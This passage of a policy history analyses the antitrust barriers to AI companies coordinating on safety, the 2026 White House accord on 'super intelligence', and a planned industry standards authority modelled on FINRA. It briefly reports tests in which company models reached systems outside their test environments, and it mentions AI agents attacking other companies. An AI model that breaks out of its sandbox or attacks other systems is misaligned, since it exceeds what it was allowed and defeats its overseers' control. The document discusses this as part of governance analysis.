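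Many antitrust experts think the companies don't need an exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published in November, collects short answers from experts the business group consulted. Most opposed a formal exemption, although several wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another rejected weighing safety against competition at all, citing the engineers' case. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

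These experts are probably right about incident databases and most kinds of testing, but they are less convincing about a binding cap on training. If existing law can't weigh public safety against reduced competition, applying it sensibly won't make the cap legal, however carefully the companies design it.

### The routes to a lawful agreement

| Route | Could it cover a joint slowdown? | Protection from private lawsuits |
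|---|---|---|
| New guidelines from the FTC and Justice Department | They could explain how the agencies would judge one | None |
| A review letter on a specific plan | Yes, if the agency is willing | None |
| Existing law on joint research and standards | No, it excludes agreements to limit output | Rule of reason, and single damages if companies give notice |
| An agreement sponsored by the president | Perhaps, if it serves national defence | A defence, if companies follow the approved plan |
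| The Schiff–Banks bill | Yes, if companies notify the Justice Department first | A defence, if companies prove good faith |
| A law that orders companies to slow down | Yes | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Guidance would be the quickest way to reassure companies. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a decision Ferguson voted against. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) objects that this removed important "safety zones". But the main safety zone covered only rivals with a combined market share of 20% or less, so the leading AI companies would probably have been too big for it. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on new guidance, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include clear protections for AI safety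 work.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on a particular plan. A reply often takes months. Neither guidance nor a letter stops customers or state attorneys general from suing, so neither would have prevented *Buist*.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. An AI standards body could therefore have more protection than the AI companies that belong to it.

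Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president sponsor agreements between rivals that help national defence. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An agreement to protect model weights from foreign spies might fit the law well. A slowdown would fit awkwardly, because Congress designed the law largely to increase production, and it would need a president who didn't see the idea as a way for leading AI companies to shut out competitors.

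Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a more direct solution in July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would protect companies that share information, or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI, to reduce any of six kinds of risk. The risks include help with biological weapons, a substantial loss of human ability to oversee or disable AI, and some dangerous forms of self-improving AI. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce such a risk. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop them.

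The word "exclusively" could cause problems for a joint training cap, because a six-month cap would also save each company a lot of computing power, and a plaintiff would say that this was part of the point. Still, the bill deals with the main legal obstacle, the fear of an antitrust suit, while leaving a government agency able to object. It doesn't require companies to keep their promises, so if they agreed on a delay, someone would still have to check that they had stopped.

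Just Security's article, whose writers helped shape the bill, compares it with an earlier exemption for cybersecurity. Companies used to hesitate to tell rivals about cyberattacks. The agencies issued reassuring guidance in 2014, but companies remained uncertain until Congress passed the exemption 20 months later. In February 2026 Congress renewed that law only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some senators also tried to add an AI exemption to this year's defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

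Felstead thinks a legal duty to stop at dangerous thresholds would be the cleanest solution, but also the least likely one in the near term. Such a duty would remove most of the antitrust problem and bind companies that never wanted to join an agreement.

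## The White House accord and the companies' planned standards authority

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how companies should control their most capable AI models. "Super intelligence" here means AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of the same day that replaces the older term with Trump's preferred one.

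Five days earlier, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* had reported that the three companies planned to launch their own safety standards body. Both schemes rely on outside auditors, and neither is backed by law.

### One page of promises

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had made the 2023 commitments to the White House. No foreign developer signed the accord.

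The accord is two pages long and one page holds the signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
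2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking is a response to recent tests, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which the companies' models reached systems outside the test environment.

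The word "should" makes the four layers sound like advice, but in another passage the signatories commit to the measures whether or not they become law, a step they say may eventually make sense. They also promise one another to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, though that commitment is easy to keep.

The accord is much weaker on what happens if a company breaks its commitments. It sets no penalty, doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings, and gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. The board committee could hold back a dangerous model, but boards could already do that. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police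 yourselves."

The four layers closely resemble the checks on American public companies' accounts. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires managers to assess their own financial controls, has outside auditors examine those controls at larger companies, and puts an independent board committee in charge of the auditor. The act also supports these layers in three ways that the accord does not. It bars auditors from selling many other services to the same client, created a regulator to inspect audit firms, and makes it a crime punishable by prison for executives to knowingly certify false accounts.

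### What the deadlines let outsiders check

The accord gave no dates, so setting them fell to the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and supervised FINRA, the brokers' regulator, when he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. One vice-chair, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had doubted the AI companies' sincerity in asking for an antitrust exemption.

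The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed five deadlines with them. The first two columns of the table follow *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team, but not how much authority it has |
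| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself, and later whether the company kept to it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check that the company is complying | Whether the committee met, if the company discloses it |

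The roadmap is the most useful of these to outsiders because a company has to announce it, so they can see whether the company meets its own dates. The internal team is the least useful because a company that already employs safety staff could meet that deadline by giving some of them a new title.

Companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline to finish. A company could receive its first report in 2028 without missing a deadline. The hiring deadline also falls a month before companies must have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. Because these standards are "internal", each company's auditor may check it against rules the company wrote for itself. Chemical makers had auditors of that kind from 2005, and researchers found no detectable effect on emissions.

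The last deadline commits a company only to "aim" to hold a meeting. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the independent board committee chooses the financial auditor so that managers don't pick who examines them. Here the auditor is due a month before the committee's meeting, so managers could well have made the choice by the time the committee meets.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, the company does both. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not specifying who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could accept a narrow assignment, or examine controls it had helped to design. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Anthropic, for example, might name METR, which has already reviewed its risk reports, while another company hires an accounting firm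 that has never tested a model. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would gain from rules that favour accredited firms like hers, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

Letting a company choose its auditor can make an audit less likely to find problems, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose there are three firms, and each has an independent 60% chance of finding a serious weakness in the company's controls. If an outside party assigns one at random, the chance of finding the weakness is 60%. If the company can predict which firms would miss the weakness and hire one of them, the weakness is found only when all three firms would have found it, which happens about 22% of the time.

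*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which suggests that this problem is real and fixable. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The auditors also had a legal limit to check against and instruments to measure pollution, and AI auditors don't yet have the equivalent of either.

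Federal officials may learn more than the public does. A separate executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier AI systems, and the administration kept it confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which advocates sent to Trump on 9 September, objected to this secrecy. The government may have good reasons to hide the details of a test for dangerous capabilities, but it is harder to see why it should hide from the public what companies have agreed to let it examine.

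The accord could still gain some legal force through other laws. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, the FTC might treat this as a deceptive business practice, as it can when a company breaks its declaration under the data-privacy scheme. Ferguson would then be enforcing a promise his own task force negotiated. A company could also write the four layers into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and would then risk a fine for ignoring them. But no company has to do this, and a company can limit its legal risk by announcing very little.

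### The standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on such a body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

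Almost everything else known about the plan comes from people who spoke anonymously. They told The Information that the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The working group has considered several well-known figures for chief executive. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says that the companies modeled the authority on FINRA. According to later press accounts, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. None of these accounts explains how it would enforce its standards.

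According to the same anonymous sources, the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order to provide it did not win enough support inside the administration. The sources may work for the companies and want them to look responsible, but their account fits what the companies have said publicly. Altman, for example, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that frontier AI needs national and international standards.

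Certifying auditors may be the authority's most useful role, because the accord requires an auditor but does not specify who is qualified to be one. The Frontier Model Forum already lets AI companies share information about risks, but it does not license auditors. If the authority published demanding criteria and refused some applicants, outsiders could trust the audits more. But the companies being audited would run the body that decides who may audit them.

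The body's membership is uncertain too. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the plan. Yet two weeks later Zuckerberg signed the accord, which also calls for audits and common standards. Meta may prefer a forum where it has equal standing with its rivals to one that three of them designed. The Chinese outlet Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) also questioned whether the rest of the industry would recognise the authority, and how it would divide the work with government regulators.

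### How it compares with FINRA

FINRA is a strange model for a body without government oversight, since most of its power comes from the government.

| Power | FINRA | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| Make firms join | Yes, Congress made membership compulsory in 1983 | No |
| Write rules | Yes, but the SEC must approve them and can rewrite them | Yes, and no outside body would have to approve them |
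| Inspect members | Yes, including their books | Not set out, though it would certify outside auditors |
| Fine or suspend members | Yes | Not set out |
| Put a firm out of business | Yes, by expelling it | No |
| Have its decisions reviewed | Yes, by the SEC and then a federal court | No public authority would review them |

The authority looks more like the Investment Bankers' Association of 1912, which had standards but no way to enforce them.

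A standards body can have some power even when no law backs it. No statute makes American utilities join INPO, the nuclear operators' inspectorate, but a utility that left would put its insurance at risk. The AI authority's members could sign contracts that let it fine them, and business customers could refuse to buy models it had not approved. Either step might make membership worth keeping, but nobody has reported that the companies are planning either. Enforcement without government supervision would also increase the antitrust risk.

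The six questions used throughout this history give similar results for the accord and the authority.

| Question | White House accord | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name an observable act or threshold? | Yes for hiring an auditor and announcing a roadmap, but no level of risk a model must stay below | It would set testing and reporting standards, whose content is unknown |
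| Who checks, and with what access? | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a board committee, with no minimum access for the auditor | Auditors it certifies, with access not set out |
| What happens after a breach, and who decides? | No penalty | Not set out |
| How cheaply can a firm leave or rewrite it? | Very cheaply, apart from bad publicity and an annoyed president | Probably cheaply, unless customers or insurers come to require membership |
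| Does it cover rivals who could undercut it? | Six American companies, without Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer | Three companies so far, with Meta reportedly opposed |
| Does a government or court stand behind it? | The White House sets deadlines but can't enforce them | No |

The accord covers more companies, including Meta and Musk's company, and the president could embarrass a company that ignored it. The authority could be more precise if its standards turn out to be good. Neither yet deprives a company of something it needs if the company breaks its promise.

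### How worried were the companies about a law?

If an industry body enforces its rules just enough to keep the government out, as in the model of brokers described earlier, a weak threat of legislation should produce a scheme that demands little. Suppose a law would cost an AI company $500 million a year. If the company thinks the law has a 20% chance of passing, it should be willing to spend up to $100 million a year on a voluntary scheme that prevents it. If it puts the chance at 2%, the limit falls to $10 million. An internal team and an auditor with no deadline look more like a response to the weaker threat.

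In September 2026 the AI companies had little reason to take seriously the threat of government regulation, which William O. Douglas of the SEC had pictured as a shotgun behind the door. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the signing, the vice-president praised the Trump administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The administration had also failed to agree on the draft order that would have given the standards authority federal oversight.

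Congress looked only slightly more threatening. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to a summary by the lobbying firm ML Strategies, it would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models and have them audited by designated organisations. This would fill much of the gap that Desai found in the accord. But for three years, the draft would also block states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. A company worried about regulation in California and New York might welcome such a law, so the prospect of it is not purely a threat.

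In the Senate, single objections blocked several AI bills that autumn, including Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if every senator consents, so any one senator can block that route. A blocked bill may still have wide support, and its sponsors can try the ordinary route, but that takes up scarce time and usually requires 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The blocked bills therefore showed AI companies that no law would arrive quickly, even after a summer in which AI agents had attacked other companies.

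The threat grew in November, when Democrats won control of Congress. The new Congress meets in January 2027, when the accord's last deadlines fall. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He could also change his mind. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

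State and European regulators were a more believable threat. The EU gained its enforcement powers in August, and California and Florida have both sued OpenAI. But an American accord without penalties does little to satisfy regulators who have their own laws, and is better suited to slowing Congress. In the experiments described earlier, modest voluntary programmes weakened support for strict regulation. The accord might do the same if politicians treat the signatures as a solution before any auditor has reported.

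### The case for starting this way

Supporters can reasonably say the accord is fast. If the companies meet the December deadlines, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing. New York finished its AI safety law in March 2026 and can't enforce it until January 2027. When a company releases a new model every few months, a mediocre audit this winter could be more useful than a good one in 2029.

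Another advantage is that AI companies know much more than most officials about how their models fail. A standard written without them could test for the wrong things. INPO's inspections work partly because its inspectors have run reactors. This expertise is a good reason to let the companies' engineers help write the tests, but it doesn't justify giving the companies the final say.

Zuckerberg stressed at the White House that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended. Audits could provide that confidence if the public learns something from them. But public confidence is a poor measure of whether the accord is working. Responsible Care, the chemical makers' programme, calmed investors even though its members' pollution fell no faster than non-members'.

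The best argument for the accord is that it could lead to a law. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU turned parts of the companies' earlier voluntary promises into legal duties. If six companies have hired auditors and set up board committees by February, Congress could require the same of everyone without inventing a system, and the signatories would find it awkward to call the requirement impossible. They would also have a selfish reason to support it, because they would already have paid for audits while their competitors had not. But the government has to follow through, because the accord would be worse than none if companies could cite it for years as a reason not to legislate.

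### The case against

Critics object to companies judging themselves. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive whose job was to defend the company, also criticised it. The accord partly answers this criticism by requiring an outside auditor, but the answer is weak as long as the company chooses the auditor, sets the auditor's assignment and decides what to publish.

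A second worry is that the leading companies will write standards that keep competitors out. Desai, who wants stricter rules for auditors, warns that assessments could become too expensive for smaller developers. If a full audit cost $10 million a year, it would take Anthropic about an hour and a quarter to bring in that much revenue at its third-quarter rate, but the same amount could be a large share of a start-up's budget. A fair scheme could require less of companies whose models are less dangerous, as California's law does by applying its strictest duties only to large developers.

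The brokers' history gives this worry some support, since the SEC had to disallow a capital requirement that their association tried to use against some firms. Under the plan for the AI authority, no agency could block its rules in this way. Smaller AI companies would have good reason to fear the authority if it had real power, while a powerless one would threaten them less but also be less useful. Federal oversight would help with both problems, so the failure of the draft order is more regrettable.

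These criticisms don't apply equally to both schemes. The authority could keep a competitor out of the market if customers began to insist on its approval, but the accord can hardly do so because it has no entry rules.

### Does AI resemble finance, nuclear power or chemicals?

By copying FINRA, the companies have implicitly compared themselves to stockbrokers. Amodei similarly likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is fairly good in some ways, since brokers also compete hard, sell to millions of people and change their products faster than a legislature can write rules. But FINRA mostly deals with misconduct that leaves records, such as a late trade report or a missing payment, and a cheated customer usually has a loss to complain about. An AI company may not know that its model is dangerous until something goes badly wrong.

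Others compare AI to nuclear power. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points instead to the reputation that companies in each industry share. The nuclear comparison captures the danger better than the financial one, but it is much less helpful on competition, because utilities had little reason to outpace one another.

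The chemical industry is a less flattering comparison. It had many competing companies, trade secrets and a shared bad reputation after Bhopal, and it responded with codes that let each company set its own targets. The accord's "internal" standards could repeat that mistake. AI is also harder to contain than chemicals. *Beyond Training* warns about openly available models, which, unlike a chemical factory, can be copied for free.

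Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI is exceptionally dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society gradually as people found uses for them. They would put more effort into making society resilient to misuse and accidents, and they warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. If they are right, a standards authority run by three leading companies could do more harm than good. But the Hugging Face attack fits their view poorly, because it happened during testing, before society had a chance to adapt to the models involved. A body that set rules for how companies test unreleased models would be useful even if AI is a normal technology in most other ways.
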